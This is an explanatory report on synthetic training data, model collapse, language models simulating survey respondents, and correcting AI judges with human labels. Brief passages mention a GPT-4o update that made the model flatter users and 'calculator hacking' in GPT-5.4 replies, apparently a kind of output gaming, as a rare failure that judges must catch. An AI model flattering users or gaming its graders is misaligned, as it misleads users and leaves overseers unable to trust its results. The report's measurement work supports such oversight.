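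Luo and colleagues used a strong external model to check and correct the answers in synthetic training data. Their method also identified skills that the model being trained was bad at and generated questions about them. It raised Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, only one point more than training on human data did. Two simpler ways of generating questions, which used the same external model, raised the score by less than half a point, so the choice of questions mattered as well as the checking of answers.

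Developers can rely on some checks much more safely than others. Repeated training against a proof checker such as Lean should not teach a model false mathematics, provided the formal statements are the intended ones. User approval is much less reliable, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

A filter also can't restore an event that the model no longer produces, because it only selects from the model's outputs. It may speed up the loss if the checker rejects unusual but correct answers. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which repeated selection for the highest reward eventually removes variety. A developer who wants to keep rare cases has to supply them from outside or ask for them specifically, as Luo and colleagues did with weak skills.

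### Synthetic data in real training

AI text has reached the web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, cite studies that found synthetic material in web content, benchmark data sets and annotations that researchers had paid people to write. They call the AI-generated share of web data significant but give no figure. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a statement from February 2024 that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, the models would produce more text in a year than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released the same year. However, much of this output stays in private conversations.

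The share of AI text in a model's training data would differ from the share on the web, because developers filter what they collect and still have copies of the web from before chatbots were common. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories don't need to set aside human text for the future, because they already collected a reserve.

Models also train on each other's output. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network and find that a model's error stays under control if the training of all its sources traces back to stable data. A developer's own real data may not be enough protection, because if one source is a model that trains only on its own output, that model's growing errors will keep entering the new model. To apply this condition, a developer would need to know where the other models' data came from, which companies rarely disclose.

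Laboratories also use synthetic data on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on generated, textbook-style text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi-4's developers credited this approach with better reasoning but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up facts. Meta has used synthetic reasoning data in a later stage of training.

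Kang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models to compare kinds of synthetic data. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. When data were plentiful, models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text.

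Training only on textbook-style text, which a model had written from scratch using keywords or outlines, gave notably poorer results on many kinds of real text. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat pure web text, but a mixture with two thirds did not. In the textbook mixtures, Kang and colleagues see the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, but they see no deterioration with rephrased text at the scales they consider foreseeable. This makes sense, because a rephrased page keeps most of the facts in the original, while a generated textbook contains only what the model had already learned.

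The large speed-up may not carry over to leading laboratories. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so some of the benefit probably came from cleaning up messy pages, which laboratories already do in other ways. The experiment also covered only one generation of training, and its main measure was average error, so it provides little evidence about rare cases or about what happens when the next model is trained on this one's output.

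None of these studies identifies a deployed model that has collapsed. Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that catastrophic failures were "not yet widespread", and the most capable models have continued to improve as AI text has spread. That is strong evidence against a general breakdown, but a model can get better at mathematics and coding while losing uncommon dialects or unusual opinions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists poorer performance on rare cases and less varied wording among the early signs of collapse.

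A developer could look for such losses by comparing how often successive models produce specific rare events. Detecting a drop from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 outputs from each model, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. Generating that many is cheap, but the developer also needs records that no model wrote to know which events to count and how often they happen among real people.

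## Can language models stand in for survey respondents?

Surveys provide human-collected ground truth about opinions. They are slow and expensive, while a language model can fill in a thousand questionnaires in minutes. If its answers matched what people would have said, a company could find out how the public feels about a product, a policy or an AI system without asking anybody.

Whether a language model's answers are good enough depends on what the survey is for. A model can estimate a national average well and still be wrong about a minority group, an individual's opinions, or which opinions go together.

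### Making a simulated respondent

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model generates when told to play respondents. The researcher usually starts from the participants in a real survey, turns what is known about each one into a few sentences, adds a question and asks for an answer. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used 20 facts about each participant in the European Social Survey, such as age, education, income and political orientation. A shortened prompt in the same style might read:

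> Answer as the following person. I am female. I am 47 years old. I live in Poland, in a country village. I finished secondary school. I place myself at 6 on a scale from left (0) to right (10). Question: How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? Scale: 0–10. Reply with a single number.

The model replies with a number, and the researcher repeats the process for each question and person. Some researchers ask the model to predict how "this person" would respond rather than to answer as that person. In Wang's tests of one small model, the two approaches predicted individuals' responses about equally well.

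A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person, and it is supposed to answer as that person would. Its prompt might contain hundreds of the person's earlier answers or an interview transcript, whereas the prompt above could describe thousands of Polish women. Polling companies use the term more loosely, sometimes for respondents simulated from a short demographic profile.

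### The first successes and warnings

Interest in using language models as survey respondents grew after Argyle and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 play thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The model's predicted votes matched the respondents' own votes 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). But the descriptions given to the model could include a respondent's party and ideology, which makes the figure less impressive, since it is usually easy to guess how a conservative Republican voted.

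Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with Americans' answers. Models tuned with human feedback most resembled people who were wealthier, more educated and politically liberal.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas and describe their feelings towards social and political groups. The average answers were close to the human ones. But the simulated answers varied far less than real answers, the links between people's characteristics and their opinions differed from those in the human data, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. Later research has mostly overlooked these warnings and generally cites the study as an example of how successful language models can be (Kennedy, Shor and Austin 2026).

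### National averages

The models still do best on averages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey for 63 countries. They measured the gap between simulated and real answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. On the American questions, the models scored 0.056 to 0.090 when they had to choose one answer for each respondent, and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave a probability for every possible answer.

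Chen and colleagues call the second set of scores essentially the human distribution, which overstates the match. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a divergence of 0.011 puts the model about 12 percentage points off, and 0.090 puts it about 33 points off. A good poll of 1,000 people usually has a sampling error within 3 points.

On some questions the models do much better than that. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports four experiments for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress, both questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

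Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. An analyst who treated those 5,000 as real respondents would report a margin of error of about 1.4 points, a fifth of the actual error. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested digital twins against the kind of high-quality opinion poll it runs. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins made some opinions look nearly universal.

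One likely cause of this false consensus is that the model gives each simulated person the most probable answer. If 70% of people in every demographic group support a policy, the model will report 100% support, even if it has estimated each group's support correctly. Drawing each answer at random, with a 70% chance of "support", would bring the total close to 70%.

Pew isn't a neutral judge, because it conducts polls and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion. But Chen and colleagues, who don't sell surveys, reached the same conclusion.

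To compare countries, a model has to put many national averages in the right order. Wang tested this with two small open models, 30 countries and 42 questions. When the models were given only a respondent's sex, age and birth year, their country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the name of the country raised this to 0.52. Further details about the respondent didn't consistently improve the correlation, and the full profile gave 0.44. The models' answers seem to depend on the respondent's country but hardly on which person from that country they are simulating.

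That idea may come from survey results in the model's training data or from national stereotypes, and a correlation can't show which. It is also not very accurate. Averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbours gave a correlation of 0.55, about the same as the model's best, and the error in level was less than a third of the model's. Larger models might do better, but they would have to do much better to be worth using when a recent survey of a neighbouring country is available.

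### The 2026 Senate elections

A model tested on old surveys may reproduce results from its training data. Verasight therefore applied its method to 14 competitive US Senate races and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 election. For each state, it drew 1,000 simulated voters from a detailed breakdown of the population and asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, how likely each voter was to support each candidate.

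| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods comes from a lean shared by all the forecasts. Without that lean, the simulated voters would have missed by about 6 points and the polls by about 5. A shared lean may be easier to correct than scattered errors, but only if it points the same way at the next election.

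The result is less decisive than the headline suggests. With only fourteen races, chance could explain a gap of this size. The election returns were also preliminary, and the polls called only one more winner correctly than the synthetic method did. Verasight makes its money from human surveys and built the synthetic method itself, so a company that sells synthetic samples might have built a better one.

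Even so, this is a demanding kind of test, and the conditions were favourable. Models have read an enormous amount about American elections, and predictions can eventually be checked against the vote. The simulated voters also depended on human data, because Verasight had matched them to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. Real polling has its own problems, including AI agents that can pass as human respondents, but errors in the human data would carry over into the simulation.

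### When correct totals hide the wrong people

A silicon sample can match the overall results for every question and still include combinations of answers that no real person gives. Suppose a city asks 100 residents whether they support a new bus lane and whether they support a congestion charge, and two silicon samples answer the same questions.

| | Support both | Bus lane only | Charge only | Support neither |
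|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Silicon sample A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Silicon sample B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In every row, 50 people support the bus lane and 50 support the charge, so anyone who checks one question at a time will find both silicon samples perfect. But if the city wants to introduce the two measures together, it needs to know how many residents support both. The true number is 40. Sample A gives 25 because it has lost the link between the two opinions, and sample B gives 50 because it leaves out everyone who holds an unusual combination.

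Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this kind of failure over 100 questions at once. They treat each person's full set of answers as a point in space, so that two people who agree on most questions are close together. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated one. Their respondent coverage gap is

d(people, simulated) / d(people, other people)

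where each d is the distance within which 95% of the real people have their nearest match. A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. A larger number means that some people have no close counterpart.

They applied the measure to Americans in the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, with six language models. For comparison, they also generated respondents with simple statistical methods. One method draws each answer independently from the real answers to that question. Another also preserves the correlations between answers to pairs of questions.

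| | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise correlations preserved | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Answers drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Language models, after correcting the totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than the patchwork before correction. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that the total for each question matched the human data, the models outperformed the patchwork but not the method that preserves correlations. The simulated answers therefore contain some information about which opinions go together, though less than a table of correlations does.

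The comparison favours the statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to match. Nobody could use those methods for a survey that has not taken place. Still, another group of real people scored 1.00 without this advantage, so the language models do fall short.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B and two Google models mostly produced typical people and left unusual real respondents without a match. On the election survey, the other three also produced respondents who resembled nobody in the human sample. Generating more respondents narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while the patchwork had reached 1.00.

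Stronger models and longer prompts narrowed the gap. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed the patchwork on the election survey. Showing each model all of a respondent's earlier answers, rather than at most three, improved every result, but no setting beat the method that preserves correlations.

The missing people matter in oversight for the same reason that rare failures do. A developer may want to know who would object to an AI system's behaviour, and the objectors may be people whose views are hard to guess from their age and party.

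### Groups

Surveys often aim to find out how groups differ, and here the models can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's answers their group explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² measures how much of the variation in people's answers is explained by their group, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figure is about 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for simulated ones.

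This measure rises when groups move apart or when people within each group become too alike. In this benchmark, the groups did move apart, with simulated gaps between them two to four times as large as the real ones. A campaign that used the models to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in half the American cases and most of the international ones. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

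Pew also found that its digital twins exaggerated differences between groups. In Verasight's first test, errors averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts the average error for groups in the first test at 10 points, and up to 30 for the smallest groups, although the national figures were within 4.

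In the Senate test, by contrast, the simulated voters made the divides between groups too small, though they got the direction of most of them right. The correlation between simulated and real group results was 0.79. Errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

The type of question may explain part of this disagreement. Party already determines most Americans' votes, so a model has little room to exaggerate its influence, whereas very few people's views on banks follow from their politics. But the Senate test also used a different model and method, which could also explain the disagreement. Either way, an analyst can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking every gap between groups by a fixed amount, because some gaps are already too small.

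### Individuals

If opinions depend little on group membership, no method can predict them well from a demographic profile. A fair test of a language model must therefore compare it with a simpler method. Chen and colleagues used half of the survey participants to build a lookup table of the usual answer for each demographic profile, then used the table to predict the other half's answers.

On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%. Many of those questions have long scales, on which a near miss counts as wrong. The gap was much smaller when measured by distance. The best model was off by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74.

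The lookup table has the advantage of data from thousands of people who were asked the question, and a silicon sample is supposed to make collecting such data unnecessary. The result shows that a language model adds nothing to predictions of individuals' answers when those data are available. For a new question, no table exists, and a model that is somewhat worse than a table may still be better than nothing.

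In Wang's study, the simulated answers contained even less information about individuals. In the main experiment, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.028, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. Wang also ran the same prompts twice and found that 95% of the variation among the simulated people in a country was random.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models simulate people better when given more data about each person. It built digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions. In 19 studies, it compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no information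 about the individual.

A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. If the answers follow a bell curve, a researcher who used the twins to guess which of two people scored higher would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Simulations based on interviews have produced much better results. Park and colleagues built simulated people from interviews or survey answers and had them answer other questions. The simulations matched people's answers 82% to 86% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The comparison makes sense because no simulation can reliably match an answer that the person would change. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% on this measure matches 68% of the original answers. Accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups than it did for simulations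 built from demographics alone.

The two results use different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, twins that always answer yes will match 80% of them without identifying who answered no. Correlation is high only if the twins predict how people differ. The studies also used different source data and types of question, so comparing them doesn't show that interviews are better than questionnaires. Park and colleagues caution that simulated people can predict individual answers well but misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample.

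Language models are not alone in making people too alike. Any method that returns its best guess for each person has this effect, because

variation in answers = variation in best guesses + variation around them

For a linear regression, the standard deviation of the best guesses equals that of the real answers multiplied by the correlation between guesses and answers. With Wang's correlation of 0.21, the guesses would have only about a fifth of the real spread. A researcher can restore the spread by adding random variation, which makes the totals look right but doesn't show which person holds which opinion. The spread of a silicon sample is therefore weak evidence of its quality. Wang's model produced about 60% of the real spread, but nearly all the differences within a country were noise.

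### Where simulation does better

Many practical questions don't require accurate simulations of individual people. In a survey experiment, for example, researchers randomly show people different versions of a message and compare the average responses. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that GPT-4 could predict the effects in 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans.

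A silicon sample can correctly predict a message's effect even when its totals are wrong. Suppose a message raises real support for a policy from 40% to 46%, and the simulated figures are 48% and 54%. Both totals are 8 points too high, so the errors cancel and the estimated effect of 6 points is correct. This works only if the model's bias is the same with and without the message. A model that overestimates how easily arguments persuade people would get the effect wrong too.

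Language models have also shown promise in market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human responses. Some of the researchers worked at the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive. Models gave unrealistic ratings when asked for a number, so the researchers let each simulated shopper reply in words. A program then compared the reply with a reference statement for each point on the scale and converted it into probabilities for each rating. This method achieved 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys.

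The method worked for averages in one familiar product category, where a model has plenty of reviews and advertisements to draw on. That may be enough for a company choosing which of 50 toothpaste ideas to test on people, because a wrong ranking does little harm if the final decision depends on real shoppers' responses. The result doesn't show that the method would work for an unfamiliar product, nor does it show which shoppers would buy a product.

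Wang likewise accepts silicon samples for exploring how countries rank, provided each question is checked first, but rejects them for drawing conclusions about individuals or the spread of opinion.

### Choices that change the answer

Running a silicon sample involves many small decisions, and some of them can reverse the result. One of Wang's questions is whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. With the usual prompt, the simulated ranking of countries was almost the reverse of the real one (correlation −0.82).

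The model probably had the right information about which countries were more tolerant but misinterpreted the scale. The question was one of 13 on which a higher number means the opposite of what the question's wording suggests, for instance because 1 stands for "agree strongly". Human participants see a card that labels the scale, but the model received only a range of digits. Ten of the 11 questions on which it ranked countries backwards were of this kind.

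Wang tested the explanation by labeling the two ends of the scale in words. When the prompt gave only digits, adding the country's name had made the ranking worse on ten of these reversed questions. With the labels, adding the name improved the ranking on eight of the ten. Individual predictions also improved, though the typical correlation rose only from 0.010 to 0.079. Two researchers could therefore ask the same model the same question and reach opposite conclusions about which countries are tolerant, depending on whether they labeled the scale.

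Extra information about respondents can also make the results worse. Adding education, occupation and household income to the prompt lowered the accuracy of Wang's country rankings, and removing income alone restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Including income worsened the results even for questions about income.

The measured match between simulated and real answers also depends on choices researchers make after the model has answered. Wang's simulated and real country averages had a correlation of 0.82 when all 42 questions were pooled, but the median correlation was 0.44 when Wang calculated it separately for each question. The pooled figure is higher mostly because answers on a 0–10 scale have larger averages than answers on a 1–4 scale, a difference a model can reproduce without knowing anything about countries. A paper could accurately describe either number as the correlation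 between simulated and real averages.

The order and labels of the answer options affect models too. Kumagae and Kaneko reduce the influence of any one prompt by randomly assigning each simulated person one of three instructions and one of three persona formats, and by shuffling the questions and any answer options that have no natural order. This is a good precaution, but it averages over the choices without showing that any of them is right.

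A researcher choosing among three instructions, three persona formats, two ways of presenting the scale, two ways of giving the answer, and first or third person has 72 possible prompts, even before she chooses a model. If she tries several and reports the one whose results seem most plausible, her expectations influence the findings. She can prevent this by publishing her choices before she runs the sample, or by reporting the results of every version. Neither step would have prevented the problem Bisbee and colleagues had, which was that their results changed when they ran the same prompt again later, so she also needs to record the exact model and keep every answer.

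Researchers can choose between the versions by checking them against real answers, and a modest number of human answers can also help correct a larger simulated sample. But the questions that already have human answers tend to be ones pollsters ask often. Verasight's system was about 2 points off on two of those and up to 12.8 points off on newer questions. A prompt that does well on presidential approval may still do badly on the question a researcher wants answered, and she can find that out only by asking some people that question.

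## How much human data can model output save?

A researcher can use people's answers to a question to measure a model's error and subtract it, while keeping the extra precision from the model's much larger set of answers. Survey statisticians did this long before language models existed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to any machine-learning system and to many statistics besides averages. The method can greatly reduce the number of human answers needed, but only up to a limit, however much model output is added.

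### Correcting the model's average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 100,000 chatbot replies people would find helpful. An AI judge marks 62% of them as helpful. The developer then draws another 500 replies at random from the same source and has both the judge and people grade them. The judge marks 61% of the 500 as helpful and people mark 53%, so the judge's figure is 8 points too high. The corrected estimate for the 100,000 replies is 62 − 8 = 54%.

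If f is the judge's grade and Y is the human one, the estimate is

(average of f over the N replies without human grades) + (average of Y − f over the n replies with them)

It is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second part removes any bias in the first. Its variance is

σ_f²/N + σ_(Y−f)²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the judge's grades and σ_(Y−f)² is the variance of the gap between human and judge. With 100,000 judged replies the first term almost vanishes. The precision then depends on how steady the gap is from one reply to the next, not on how large it is. If a judge gave every reply exactly 8 marks too many out of 100, a single human grade would be enough to correct it.

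In the example, suppose the judge passed 50 replies that people rejected and rejected 10 that people passed. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human grades alone. If the judge's grades were unrelated to people's, the same totals of 61% and 53% would give a margin of 6.1 points, and the developer would do better to use the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by weighting the judge's grades according to how well they predict the human ones. In the first case, the best weight is about 0.78, which cuts the margin from 3.0 to 2.8 points.

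An analyst who counted the judge's grades as human grades would report 62%, give or take 0.3 points. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as ground truth or apply a rule of thumb such as combining several prompts.

The correction works only if the human-graded replies are a random sample of the replies the developer wants to measure. If people had graded only replies that drew complaints, the 8 points would be the judge's error on those replies. The judge also must not have learned from the 500 human grades. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small and the margin too narrow. A researcher who tries 72 prompts and keeps the one that best matches her human answers has a milder form of this problem,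 so she needs new human answers for the correction.

### Effective sample size

The saving follows from the variance. With unlimited model answers and a weight of λ on them, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λ Cov(Y,f)) / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y,f)/σ_f², where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, and ρ is the correlation between human and model answers. Human answers alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n. So n human answers, with the model's help, are as precise as

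n / (1 − ρ²)

human answers without it. This number is the effective sample size.

| Correlation between human and model answers | Effective size of 1,000 human answers | Human answers saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1,099 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 81 |

As a rule of thumb for planning studies, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) suggests that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the human labels. Because the correlation is squared, a moderately good model saves few labels.

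Generating more model output soon adds little. If the correlation between model and human answers is 0.7, then 1,000 human answers count as about 1,800 when combined with 10,000 model answers, and about 1,940 when combined with 100,000. The limit is 1,961, however many model answers are added.

A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it. Chen, Guo and Li point to earlier work by Broska and colleagues on this problem. For an average, the best number of model answers per human answer is

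√( ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × cost of a human answer / cost of a model answer )

Suppose a human answer costs $5 and a model answer costs one cent. If the two kinds of answer have a correlation of 0.7, a researcher should buy about 22 model answers for each human one. With that mix, $5,000 buys the precision of 1,800 human answers instead of 1,000. If the correlation is 0.3, the same money buys the precision of about 1,070. In both cases she should still spend more than 95% of the budget on human answers.

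### Correlations in practice

Simulated survey respondents do poorly by this measure. The digital twins described earlier, with an average correlation of 0.20, would make 1,000 real answers as useful as about 1,042. Wang's simulated Europeans, with a correlation of 0.028 or less, would make them as useful as 1,001 at most.

Satellite models of poverty do much better. With a model that explains 75% of the variation in wealth between neighbourhoods, a survey of 1,000 neighbourhoods could estimate average wealth as precisely as a survey of 4,000 without the model. The 75% includes differences between countries, so the saving within one country may be smaller. Interviewers would still have to visit 1,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

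AI judges fall between the two. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) review earlier attempts to correct these judges and report that the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled. A gain of 50% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

These gains depend on how strongly a judge's verdicts correlate with human labels, and a judge can agree with people most of the time yet correlate with them only weakly. The detector described earlier catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 15% of everything else. If half of all conversations contain a failure, its correlation with the truth is 0.7, and 1,000 human labels count as nearly 2,000. If only 1% contain one, the correlation drops to 0.19 and 1,000 labels count as 1,038. The detector is still right 85% of the time, but most of its flags are now false alarms. If it wrongly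 flagged only 1% of the conversations without a failure, the 1,000 labels would count as about 1,630.

### The limit on AI judges

Developers most want a judge to help evaluate their newest model, which may be better than any model available to grade it. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is worse than the model it grades, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy rejects all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones. Half of its 20 rejections are mistakes, and only a person or an answer key can show which half. Its grades have a correlation of 0.67 with the correct grades, so 500 human labels combined with them estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 900 human labels alone. A judge that accepted all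 100 answers would also grade 90 correctly, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

If the model is right with probability b, its true scores have a variance of b(1 − b). A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model leaves a variance of at least (1 − b)/2 unexplained, which is at least 1/(2b) of the original. The effective sample size is therefore at most 2b times the number of labels, and so never more than twice that number. The limit is 1.8 times for a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.4 times for one that is right 70% of the time.

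The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, labels chosen uniformly at random, and methods that are right on average, and it assumes the judge is right at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to judges that give probabilities, but only for developers who use prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the ceiling rises in proportion. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each label count as 20.

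This still allows large savings in human data where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A program that runs code against good tests may rarely misjudge code that a model struggled to write. Judging whether a legal argument is sound may be about as hard as writing one, so the limit would apply there.

Dorner and colleagues used strong 2024 models to grade other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With yes-or-no grades, the saving in ground-truth labels exceeded a factor of two only when the best models graded Llama2-7b, which was far weaker. In most other cases it was well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. The saving was closer to two, but still below it, when GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot replies on another benchmark, MT-Bench. Both the judges and the models they grade have improved since then.

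Without correction, a judge can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Model A gets those 84 and 4 more right, and model B gets those 84 and 8 more right. If the developer uses the judge's answers as the key, A scores 96 and B scores 92, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error. The pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more here than its accuracy. In one of the simulations, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random left the MMLU ranking almost intact.

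Evaluators of the strongest models therefore still need the same order of magnitude of human labels. Telling a success rate of 65% from one of 70% takes nearly 1,400 cases per model, and a judge within the theorem's limit would reduce that only to about 1,000.

### Rare failures

When failures are rare, the limit can apply even to a judge that is far more capable than the model it grades. Calculator hacking appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A judge that misgrades 100 of every 100,000 replies is 99.9% accurate, but it still makes more mistakes than the model does. Even if all its mistakes are false alarms, adding its grades to 1,000 random human labels is only as useful as having about 1,350 human labels.

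Having people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies would be wasteful here, since the sample would probably include no failures. The developer can instead have people read all 135 flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, then combine the two results. This gives an exact count of the failures the judge caught. It is a form of stratified sampling, and the theorem does not rule out doing better this way.

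The failures it missed are harder to count. If people read 3,000 unflagged replies and find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate among all unflagged replies is below about 1 in 1,000, which is nearly three times the rate of calculator hacking. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 replies and find no failures.

### How many respondents a language model is worth

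Prediction-powered inference needs some human answers to the question being studied. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) consider a researcher who has human answers to many similar questions but none to that one.

She has the model simulate respondents for the old questions and calculates a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each. When k is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the human average. As k grows, they narrow around the model's own average and begin to exclude the human one. She takes the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average often enough, and simulates that many respondents for the new question. In one illustration, the true share is 40% and the model's is 60%. With up to 6 simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18 it excludes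 the true share.

Huang and colleagues adjust this number for the way they widen the intervals, then interpret it as the size of a hidden group of real people. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person inside. On this interpretation, asking the model 10,000 times is like interviewing the same few people repeatedly.

On 385 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, GPT-4o's output was about as informative as answers from 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 mathematics questions for schoolchildren, the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, and each model's output was only as informative as answers from about 20 people or fewer. This may be because a model that can easily answer the questions is bad at predicting which ones children get wrong.

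A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, and a poll of 20 has a margin of about 22 points. Polls this small could be enough for a researcher to discard a hopeless idea before paying for a survey. Another 58 answers would hardly matter to a researcher who already has 1,000 real ones.

The figure of 58 depends on the prompt and the set of questions as well as on GPT-4o. Because the intervals must cover the truth 95% of the time, the questions on which the model does worst largely determine the figure. The 95% guarantee assumes that a new question comes from the same pool as the old ones, and this assumption is least safe for questions nobody has asked before.

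### Trust, correct or walk away

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes rules for companies that use simulated customers. The rules start from two ways a synthetic panel can be wrong: it can contain the wrong mix of people, or give the wrong answers for the people it contains.

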